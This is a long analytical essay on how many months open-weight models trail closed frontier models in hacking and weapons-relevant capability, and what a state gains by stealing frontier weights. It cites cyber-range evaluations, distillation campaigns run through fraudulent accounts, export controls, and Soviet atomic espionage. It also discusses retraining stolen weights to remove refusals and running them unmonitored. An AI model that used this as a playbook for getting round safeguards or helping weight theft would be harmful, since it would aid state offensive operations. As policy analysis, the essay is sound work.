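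Kimi K3 came closer on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, says that no publicly released model had completed it before April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so in two of ten attempts. With only ten runs each, the difference between one success and two could be chance. Kimi K3 was therefore only about three months behind in being able to complete the attack at all, but by July the best closed models were succeeding six or seven times out of ten.

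### Why Wired's report looks so different

In November 2026 Wired reported on a study by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, in which an open-weight DeepSeek model came close to a restricted OpenAI model at breaking into simulated networks. In one scenario, a model had to enter a company's network through a public website, and in the other it had to compromise one company to reach another. GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to trusted partners through a programme called Daybreak, achieved about 81 per cent of the goals and the DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

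In the second, harder scenario, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals (87 per cent) and DeepSeek's open model achieved 21 (68 per cent). This gap of 19 percentage points is larger than the gap between their overall scores. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian report on the study, describes the overall scores as averages across the two tests. If both tests counted equally, DeepSeek's model must have been slightly ahead in the first scenario, with about 78 per cent to OpenAI's 75.

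This is easier to reconcile with the results for Kimi K3. Vals gave credit for intermediate goals, so a model could score well without finishing an attack. Breaking into an ordinary company network may also take less original work than writing an exploit for Chrome, which is among the most closely examined software in the world. The Vals test also came almost four months later and used a different open model, so some of the difference may reflect progress in open models.

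Vals may also not have tested OpenAI's strongest model. The Geek calls the Daybreak model OpenAI's most advanced for hacking, but on 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for selected customers. In OpenAI's own test of the previous generation, the specialised model beat the corresponding Sol model at finding new flaws and judging their severity. If Vals tested a weaker model, its comparison makes the lag look shorter than it is.

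Easy tests can also make a weaker model look nearly equal to a stronger one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100 per cent of the time on the company's simpler network attacks, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 94 per cent. But when AISI tested both models on Zero Energy, a hardened simulated network with endpoint protection and no deliberately planted route to the target, Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

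Constantin (July 2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, explained that once the best models solve nearly everything in a test, a weaker model can approach their score without approaching their ability. Reports that an open model is "nearly level" therefore mean little unless the test is hard enough to separate the best closed models from each other.

### American rivals and Chinese laboratories

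No evaluator appears to have published a lag in months between the leading US laboratories, so the closest substitute is to compare models released at about the same time. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both came out in April 2026. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch, so OpenAI matched Anthropic within weeks.

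In the CAISI scores in the table above, which model led depended on the test. GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles, by 70.5 to 65.6, but Mythos Preview led on ExploitBench by 57.2 to 40.7. A thief who wanted a good general hacking model could have stolen either, while one who wanted exploits had reason to prefer Mythos Preview. The last section tied the value of securing only the leader to the size of its lead, so that value can differ between capabilities even on the same day. Brundage's judgement that no company was more than a few months ahead remains an informed estimate.

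The measurements above also indicate how far China trails, because the strongest open-weight models in these tests were Chinese. On CAISI's scale of hacking ability, Chinese models have improved since early 2025 but have stayed behind US models throughout, according to The Decoder. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 74 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. That November, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading US models.

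These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Unreleased Chinese models would shorten the head start from a theft, and unreleased US models would lengthen it. No public measurement shows which effect is larger.

### Biology and chemistry

A measurement of the lag in biology or chemistry would be more relevant to Anthropic's weapons thresholds than any of the hacking results, but there does not seem to be one. AISI warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from its hacking tests.

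The closest available evidence is third-hand. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a TechCrunch report on tests by the non-profit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. "A few months" could mean two or six, and the estimate doesn't separate hacking from biology.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models did. But CAISI scored only whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were right. The results therefore measure how willing GLM-5.2 is to help, but not how useful its help would be.

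General science tests don't settle the matter either. The near-tie on GPQA mostly reflects that the test has become too easy. On FrontierScience, a harder set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 per cent and Mythos Preview 83 per cent, a smaller gap than on any of the hacking tests. But olympiad problems have little in common with the practical difficulties of making a weapon.

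The UK has tested frontier models on more practical work. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the UK's science and technology department, says AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been out of their reach. It gives no separate figure for open-weight models, and applying the hacking figures to a biological or chemical threshold would be a guess. The lag may be close to zero if weapons work mostly needs textbook knowledge, on which open models already do well, but it could be longer than seven months if the work needs the kind of persistent problem-solving on which GLM-5.2 stalled in AISI's network.

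### What a lag of four to seven months means in capability

One way to turn months into capability uses the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. If this length doubles every D months, a lag of L months means that the frontier model can handle tasks

2^(L/D)

times as long as the open model can. Suppose that D is four months. A four-month lag then makes the tasks twice as long, and a seven-month lag makes them 3.4 times as long. If an open-weight model could do a hacking job that takes an expert eight hours, the best closed model could do one that takes 16 to 27 hours.

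A given lag matters less when capabilities double more slowly. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks, based on models released since 2024. At the end of 2025, the UK government's estimate was roughly eight months for some hacking tasks.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a 4-month lag | Advantage from a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 times | 3.4 times |
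| 5.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |

Computing budgets can matter as much as the lag. GPT-5.3-Codex could complete half of the hacking tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. The increase of 3.4 times matches the effect of a seven-month lag in the top row of the table. Someone with an open model and plenty of computing power may therefore match a closed model running on a smaller budget. The closed model's owner can also spend more, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. But a state that already has a cheap open model would gain less from a theft if it lacked the chips to run the stolen one as intensively.

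Task length is also a poor guide to the gap when one model can do something the other cannot. On arbitrary code execution, Kimi K3 scored zero and the leading US models scored 20, a difference that can't be expressed as a multiple. Partial exploits wouldn't be enough for an attacker who needs to run code on the target.

### Why the next lag may be different

The conversion above assumes that capability grows smoothly, but hacking capability has not done so recently. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps it has seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2's four-month lag is measured against Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, before those jumps. AISI says the result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps.

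A jump at the closed frontier can lengthen the measured lag even if open models keep improving at the same rate. In an invented example, the closed frontier gains one point a month, and open models follow the same path four months later. In month 10 the closed frontier jumps by an extra 8 points, from 10 to 18. The open models reach 10 points in month 14, so an evaluator still measures a lag of four months. If they continue at one point a month, they reach 18 points in month 22, 12 months after the closed frontier did. Between months 14 and 22, the measured lag grows by one month every month.

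But if their developers can copy whatever caused the jump, they also jump to 18 points in month 14, and the lag stays at four. The measurement in month 14 cannot show which of these will happen.

A model stolen just before the jump is 4 points better than the open alternative and is worth 8 point-months to the thief. A model stolen just after the jump is 12 points better. It is worth 72 point-months if the open models have to close the whole gap gradually, and 40 if they copy the jump after four months. In the latter case the lag is unchanged, but the theft is still worth five times as much as one just before the jump. A lag averaged over a year can therefore badly understate what a developer stands to lose in a particular month.

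The evidence since April 2026 is mixed. Kimi K3's one successful run on The Last Ones suggests part of the jump spread within about three months, but its failure to achieve code execution suggests another part did not. In October, Barry published an estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That would put it level with the frontier of around March or April at the latest, roughly when Mythos Preview appeared. This would fit a lag that grows after a jump, although Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures may not be comparable.

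Averaging measured lags also makes diffusion look faster than it is, because the average includes only capabilities that open models have already matched, and the ones that spread fastest are matched first. For capabilities not yet matched, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum for the lag.

The lag for Zero Energy has no end date yet. GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after the first models completed The Last Ones. According to CursDeGuvernare, AISI's forecasts had been too low even though it kept raising them during the year. The results AISI announced in early December 2026 covered three OpenAI models. Astra had been out for about three months by then, so if no open-weight model could match them, the lag was already at least that long.

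It is less clear how much this lead would be worth to a state. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. No human defenders were watching the network, AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and a misconfigured router gave the models direct access to internal systems. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

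## Why the lag is short, and what could lengthen it

Capabilities spread within months because training gets cheaper, competitors arrive at the same methods, rivals train on a leader's outputs, and some developers publish their weights. State-proof security doesn't stop any of this, because none of it requires stealing weights. Governments and developers can slow some of these routes, which would lengthen the head start that a theft would bring.

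### Cheaper training

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown set out the basic model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. If a developer spends i dollars on training, the performance p of its model is

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where fₕ converts dollars into calculations and fₐ converts calculations into performance. Better chips improve the first conversion and better algorithms improve the second. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5.

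This lets more people afford any given level of performance (the access effect) and also gives everyone more performance for the same money (the performance effect). Suppose a dangerous ability appears above a certain level of performance. The biggest spender reaches that level first, a mid-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the biggest spender has a much better model, perhaps with abilities that nobody else has, so a capability can spread widely without the leader losing its lead.

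Tasks with a performance ceiling are an exception. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys a useful advantage on that task, and smaller developers catch up. Similarly, a weapons programme that needs only a set level of help gains little from a model that can give more.

### How long a rival needs

Suppose a rival has a tenth of the computing power that the leader used to train its model. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e each year (a rate here, not the mathematical constant), the rival can match that model after

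ln(10) / ln(e)

years. The difficulty is that estimates of e range from about 3 to 60.

The estimate of 3 comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. It covers 2012 to 2023 and includes only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) later estimated about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, used three generations of Meta's Llama models to work out how much capability increases with computing power, and attributed the remaining progress to efficiency.

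The highest estimates are in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least computing power that any model had needed to reach each of a series of capability levels. At the median level, the requirement fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Source | Wait if the rival's computing power stays the same | Wait if it grows fivefold a year |
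|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho's 2024 study | 2.1 years | 10 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 8 months |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 6 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | 5 months |

The last column adds growth in the rival's own budget. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A rival that starts with a tenth of the leader's computing power and grows at this rate may never catch up with the leader, but it soon has as much as the leader used for an earlier model. Its wait is ln(10)/ln(5e) years.

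The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues left out models trained by distillation because they were studying how computing power relates to capability in the final training run. MIRI wanted to know how fast followers catch up by any means, so its figure includes some of the gains from distillation and from post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason at length. MIRI's figure is therefore more relevant to a thief's head start.

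MIRI's method is also noisier. For one capability level, it gave an improvement of about 30,000 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how such numbers can arise. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month extrapolates to 5¹² (244 million) times a year. In the comments on the LessWrong version, a critic objected that catching up with a wastefully trained model such as Grok isn't the same as catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When the author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

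The lower estimates are also uncertain. Ho and colleagues get central values of 4, 5 and 20 from the three Llama generations, with a full range of 1 to 50. The Epoch AI newsletter's author, who also worked on the 6-times estimate, guesses the true rate is about 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's author expects 20, with an interval of 2 to 200.

If efficiency improves 10 to 16 times a year, a rival that starts with a tenth of the leader's computing power and grows it fivefold a year would catch up in six to seven months. This is close to the measured lags, but it is weak confirmation because the one-tenth share is an assumption. If the rival's computing power didn't grow, efficiency would have to improve about 50 times a year for it to catch up in seven months, and 1,000 times a year for it to catch up in four. Both rates are well above 16, so the developers of the best open-weight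 models must have more computing power than that or be getting help from the leaders' work.

Cheaper chips make a smaller difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before. For a rival with a tenth of the leader's money and a sixfold yearly efficiency gain, that shortens the wait from 15 months to 13.

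### Competitors who find the same methods

Leading companies now publish little about how they train models. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but four years later it disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. Competitors have stayed close anyway. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, and that the frontier advances by 0.55 units a year. These models, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were therefore within about four months of progress of each other.

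The first company to reach a capability shows its rivals that it is possible, which saves them from spending on approaches that might fail. Much of the progress may come from better training data. Epoch AI's newsletter favours this as a partial explanation, because model designs have changed too little to account for such large gains. Rivals can buy or generate good data, and they can hire people who know what worked elsewhere.

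### Training on a leader's outputs

A company that distils a competitor's model normally sees only the text of the model's answers. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that the company doesn't see the probabilities the model assigned to alternative words, which it would have if it were distilling its own model.

The savings can still be large. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger language model's ability for 3 per cent of its training compute. If efficiency improves 6 times a year, developers would otherwise wait almost two years for a saving that large. DistilBERT was small and its makers had full access to the original, so a company that can only use the original through someone else's app would probably save less.

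In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee on China that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models (Defense One, 2026). The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

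DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished responses, which produces examples of step-by-step thinking. It also had Claude grade other answers against criteria, so that the grades could guide DeepSeek's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Follow-up campaigns can therefore begin almost as soon as a model is released.

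In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but said distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic linked accounts to laboratories through internet addresses, payment patterns and staff profiles. These links are reasonable evidence of who sent the queries, but they don't show how much the answers improved anyone's model.

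Even the accusers think distillation copies only part of a model's ability. Kratsios wrote in an April memo that distilled models do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* that distillation can bring China "within a few months" of the US frontier but not level with it.

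Distillation may not transfer the capabilities that matter most for weapons. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at building exploits because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. Moonshot could collect many examples of Claude's ordinary programming work but few of advanced hacking. If so, distillation shortens the lag least for the dangerous capabilities that developers guard most closely, and a thief would gain more from the weights than general benchmarks suggest. This explanation fits the scores, but nobody has tested it. Exploits for Chrome are very hard to write, and Kimi K3 might have failed at them whatever its training data. Moonshot could also combine general skills learned from Claude with its own hacking data.

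### Publishing the weights

The first three routes spread a capability only to organisations that can train large models. Publication spreads it to everyone else, including states with no serious AI laboratory, in a single day.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 led to a public dispute over whether the United States should restrict open-weight models. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, cites reports that some officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open-weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. By August, Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 200 signatories, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight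 AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

The signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers will find more flaws than one company can. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since intruders can breach those too. They ask lawmakers to target unlawful extraction without restricting distillation itself, which most developers use.

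Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He thinks a ban on use by American businesses would protect companies like his from competition without stopping misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear is an authoritarian government having better models than the United States, whether or not it publishes them. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's military and security service.

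He disagrees with the letter about who benefits from wide access. He argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against that virus would take years. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle the question case by case. The Trump administration also backs open weights and legitimate distillation while accusing Moonshot of theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A general ban has so little support among the main American participants that publishing weights will probably remain a fast way to spread any capability that testing doesn't catch.

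### Export controls on chips

Amodei's first proposal is to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, which he says cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. The catch-up formula gives a rough idea of the possible effect. Suppose efficiency improves 6 times a year and a Chinese laboratory has a tenth of the leader's computing power. If both increase their computing power fivefold a year, the laboratory lags by eight months. If controls cut its growth to twofold a year, the lag rises to 11 months. A year later, the laboratory has a twenty-fifth of the leader's computing power and will need more than 15 months to match a model the leader trains then.

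Controls have this effect only if companies can't get around them. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department is investigating Chinese companies' access to American chips.

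Some people take the short lag as proof that controls have failed. Anthropic replies that Chinese progress depends in significant part on distillation, and that distilling at scale needs advanced chips too. Kimi K3 is poor evidence for either view, because Moonshot is accused of getting around the controls and copying from Fable. If the accusations are true, the model doesn't show what a Chinese laboratory could do without American chips or outputs; otherwise, Chinese laboratories are stronger on their own than Anthropic believes.

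### Rising training costs

The lag would also lengthen if the leaders' budgets grew faster than everyone else's, because efficiency gains would then have to close a wider gap. Pilz, Heim and Brown report that AI companies' spending on computing power rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders.

Efficiency gains may favour big spenders. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the design it replaced, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing power. The paper could account for less than a hundredfold improvement in efficiency at small scales, although an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. A small group that waits for training to get cheaper may therefore wait much longer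 than the table suggests.

This probably matters less for a major state. A laboratory with a tenth of the frontier's computing power still works at a scale where most of the gains are available. The experiments also used tiny models, with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the conclusions about large models are extrapolations. Money has also recently been a weaker barrier than this argument implies. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably trained it with less computing power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

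### Limits on distillation

Developers can try to detect distillation and close the accounts involved. Anthropic looks for repetitive prompts and coordinated traffic, and shares technical indicators with other companies. But the laboratories buy access from resellers that replace each closed account with a new one, and one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, which suggests that the countermeasures hadn't stopped distillation by the summer.

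Penalties might do more. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In July the Treasury Secretary said he was considering sanctions on Moonshot, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. A company that sells to American customers or needs American chips has much more to lose from such penalties than a laboratory that works only for its own government.

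The surest way to lengthen the lag is to keep the best model off the market. Francis (2026) argues that foreign companies can distil anything publicly available, so the US government may end up paying for the strongest models and keeping them for itself and its partners. Anthropic already sells Fable widely while restricting the more capable Mythos. Nobody can distil a model they can't query, but the developer gives up revenue by restricting it. The restricted model also becomes the most attractive one to steal, because a foreign laboratory has no easier way to learn from it.

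### Open developers holding back

Open developers could also delay publication or keep their most dangerous models closed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access, with full publication only after credible evidence that the developer can control the risks.

The proposal has the same weakness as security at a single laboratory. One company can publish what another considers too dangerous, and a single release would end the delay for everyone. Amodei accepts that his testing requirement would have to be global and would need China's agreement. He thinks China may agree to it for biological weapons, because it has its own reasons to fear them.

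Even if every developer stopped publishing weights, some states would be affected more than others. A state that depends on published models would wait longer for new capabilities, while one whose own companies had decided not to publish could still ask them for the model. Unpublished weights would also need protection. If Moonshot kept its next model private for safety reasons but stored it on a poorly defended network, a third country could steal it there without having to attack an American laboratory.

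### How the routes interact with theft

State-proof security at one developer prevents a state from copying that developer's weights. The state can still train its own model, hire people who know the methods, buy access under false names to distill the model, or wait for somebody to publish. If the security works, the state will probably put more effort into these alternatives, and distillation is the cheapest of them for a state with a good laboratory.

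Restricting the other ways to catch up makes theft more attractive. In the export-control example, the lag grows from eight months to more than 15. The value of a single stolen model rises with the square of the lag, so that value more than triples. A government that succeeds in restricting chips and distillation would therefore have a stronger reason to pay for weight security than one that fails.

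## What a state can do with a head start of months

Six months is more than enough time for most hacking operations, but only a small part of the time a weapons programme takes. What a state gains from a stolen model with the same head start therefore depends heavily on what it wants the model for. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a state using stolen frontier weights, so the evidence has to come from test results, arithmetic and earlier thefts of technology.

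### What the file gives a thief and what it lacks

A state that steals a model's weights gets a working model that it can train to stop refusing requests and can use without anyone else being able to monitor it. It can also train the model further on secret material that no government would send to a foreign company, such as weapons data or intercepted messages.

However, the file doesn't show how to make a better model. According to Banerjee, weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer trained the model. He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, since a thief might get trade secrets by asking it. One of his readers doubts this, because today's models can't describe all the methods used to train them. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the research secrets too.

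The need for secrecy also limits what a state can do with the model. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, so that it could recognise a stolen copy offered to the public. He thinks states would be unlikely to publish a stolen American model because of the diplomatic consequences. A state could sell the file to another government, and Banerjee guesses that some might pay $100 million or more, but he doubts the file would be worth much if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. Most likely, a few trusted agencies would keep the model for themselves.

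### The chips needed to run a stolen model

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, so any estimate of the hardware needed to run one rests on assumptions. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the model needs another terabyte of memory for the text it is working on. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip from 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need 22 of them. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so it would take three servers, or 24 chips. If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, the hardware costs about $1 million.

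A set-up of this size can work on many tasks at once. The table assumes 30, which is a guess, since the true number depends on the model's design and how quickly it must answer. The last column is also a judgement, because governments don't publish how many chips they control.

| Tasks running at once | Chips | Rough cost | States that could probably manage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | $1 million | Almost any, including heavily sanctioned ones |
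| 1,000 | 800 | $32 million | Most states with a large intelligence service |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | $3.2 billion | The United States, China and perhaps a few rich countries with large data centres |

Export controls would hardly stop a determined state from getting 24 chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and a state could also rent chips through a front company. Even Russia, with its shortage of chips, could probably run hundreds of copies of the model for its intelligence services.

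Computing power therefore limits how widely a state can use a stolen model more than whether it can use one. With 800 chips, a government could run the model for its hackers and weapons scientists but not for its whole economy. It would need many more chips to speed up its own AI research, because experiments need computing power too.

### Hacking operations

GPT-6 Astra's median successful attack on AISI's hardened simulated network took 42.6 hours. At that pace, one copy could make 67 attempts during a four-month head start (about 2,900 hours), and thirty copies on the $1 million set-up could make about 2,000. If one attempt in a hundred got into a real network, the state would have entered 20 networks before an equally good open model appeared.

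The 1 per cent success rate is invented, and it is far below Astra's rate in the test because real targets are harder. A state's hackers also have to choose targets, hide their tracks and read what they copy, so a real operation might take weeks rather than days, which still fits easily into four months.

It is harder to say how much of this the state could have done without the stolen model. A state that can steal weights from a well-defended company is already good at hacking, so the model would mainly let the same staff run more operations. A weaker state that bought the stolen weights might gain new abilities, such as writing exploits for a modern browser.

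The results of a hacking operation can also outlast the head start. Advanced intrusions often go unnoticed for years, so a state that enters a ministry's network in month 3 may still be reading the ministry's email in month 30. By then, anyone might be able to download a model capable of the same intrusion, but the ministry may have used a similar model to repair the flaw that let the intruder in, so a state that waited for the open model might never get that access.

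Unreported software flaws lose their value faster than access to a network does. Once many people have a model that finds such flaws, someone will probably report them and the software's maker will fix them. A state with a short head start therefore has good reason to use the flaws quickly to install something that will keep working after they are fixed.

### Weapons programmes

A model can help a weapons programme with reading, calculation, design and planning. But it can't supply materials, build a plant or carry out a physical test, and these steps often take years.

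Suppose a programme needs five years, and a stolen model speeds up all its work by 25 per cent during a six-month head start. The programme does 7.5 months' work in six months, which saves about 1.5 months out of 60. If the model speeds up only a third of the work that determines the finishing date, the saving falls to about half a month.

Even 1.5 months is slightly too high, because it assumes that a programme without the stolen model would never speed up. In month 6 that programme could download an equally good open model and run 25 per cent faster from then on. If the model makes the work s times as fast and the head start lasts L months, the theft brings the finishing date forward by

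L(1 − 1/s)

months. With a speed of 1.25 and a head start of six months, this gives 1.2 months.

| Speed with the model | Work done during the six-month head start | Time the theft saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times normal | 7.5 months' worth | 1.2 months |
| 2 times | 12 months' worth | 3 months |
| 3 times | 18 months' worth | 4 months |
| 10 times | 60 months' worth | 5.4 months |

If a state steals a model six months before the open model is released, the theft saves its programme at most six months, however powerful the model is. A programme that waits for the open model can take all the same steps six months later.

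These figures also apply only if the state has no AI help while it waits. If an older open model already lets it work at 1.2 times normal speed, the stolen one raises that only to 1.25 times, and the theft saves about a week.

### When a single result is enough

An average speed-up can be misleading if the programme is stuck on one problem. A stolen model that solved that problem in an afternoon might be worth much more than one that made everybody 25 per cent faster, and the state would keep the solution after the head start ended. The time saved could then approach the full six months, which is five times the earlier figure and a tenth of the whole programme.

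The saving still can't exceed the head start if the open model would have solved the same problem in month 6. But the open model might not have solved it by then. A model can come close to the frontier on some tasks and still lack the one ability a programme needs, as Kimi K3's failure to build full browser exploits shows. The head start in that ability lasts until another model has it.

A head start of a few months can also matter more than its length suggests if a war or crisis occurs during it. For network intrusions, the advantage isn't limited to those months at all, because the opportunity to break in may be gone by the time the open model arrives.

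### What espionage did for the Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of the historian David Holloway's book, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviets could have built a bomb without intelligence about the American one. By that estimate, espionage would have saved them about one and a half to three years. Ord (2022) says the usual estimate is one to two years, though nobody can know for sure, and cites the historian Richard Rhodes's estimate of two.

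Rhodes attributes those two years mainly to one piece of information. In March 1943, Soviet spies reported that reactors could make plutonium and that plutonium could be used in a bomb. Without the spies, Soviet scientists would have learned this in August 1945, when the United States dropped a plutonium bomb and published an official account of the project. The head start was therefore 29 months, and Rhodes estimates that it saved about 24. This is good evidence that learning a single fact early can save most of the length of the head start, and it fits the rule that the time saved can't exceed the head start.

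Ord describes another case where very little information was enough. Soviet physicists had wrongly concluded that every reactor needed enriched uranium, which they didn't have. When spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were working on reactors without it, the Soviet physicists reconsidered and solved the problem almost immediately. A capable AI model might also correct a mistaken assumption that has held up a weapons programme for years.

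American scientists published an important paper in 1940, but the Soviets discovered it only three years later, after espionage had drawn their attention to plutonium. If a weapons programme can overlook a published paper for three years, it could also be slow to discover what an open-weight model can do. The real head start would then be longer than the gap between release dates.

A British report that a bomb was feasible, obtained by Soviet spies, reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941. Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the government also left this information unused at first, because the German army was approaching Moscow and the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, who went on to lead the project, saw the report about a year later. A delay that long would use up the whole head start from a model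 stolen today. But a state can test a stolen model by running it, so suspicion would probably delay it by days rather than a year.

### Why the Soviet bomb still took years

The Soviet project lacked materials more than ideas. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, says the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy slowed it most. A trust under the head of the American project controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. In 1945 a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The lowest usual estimate of the time that years of espionage saved the whole project is also about a year.

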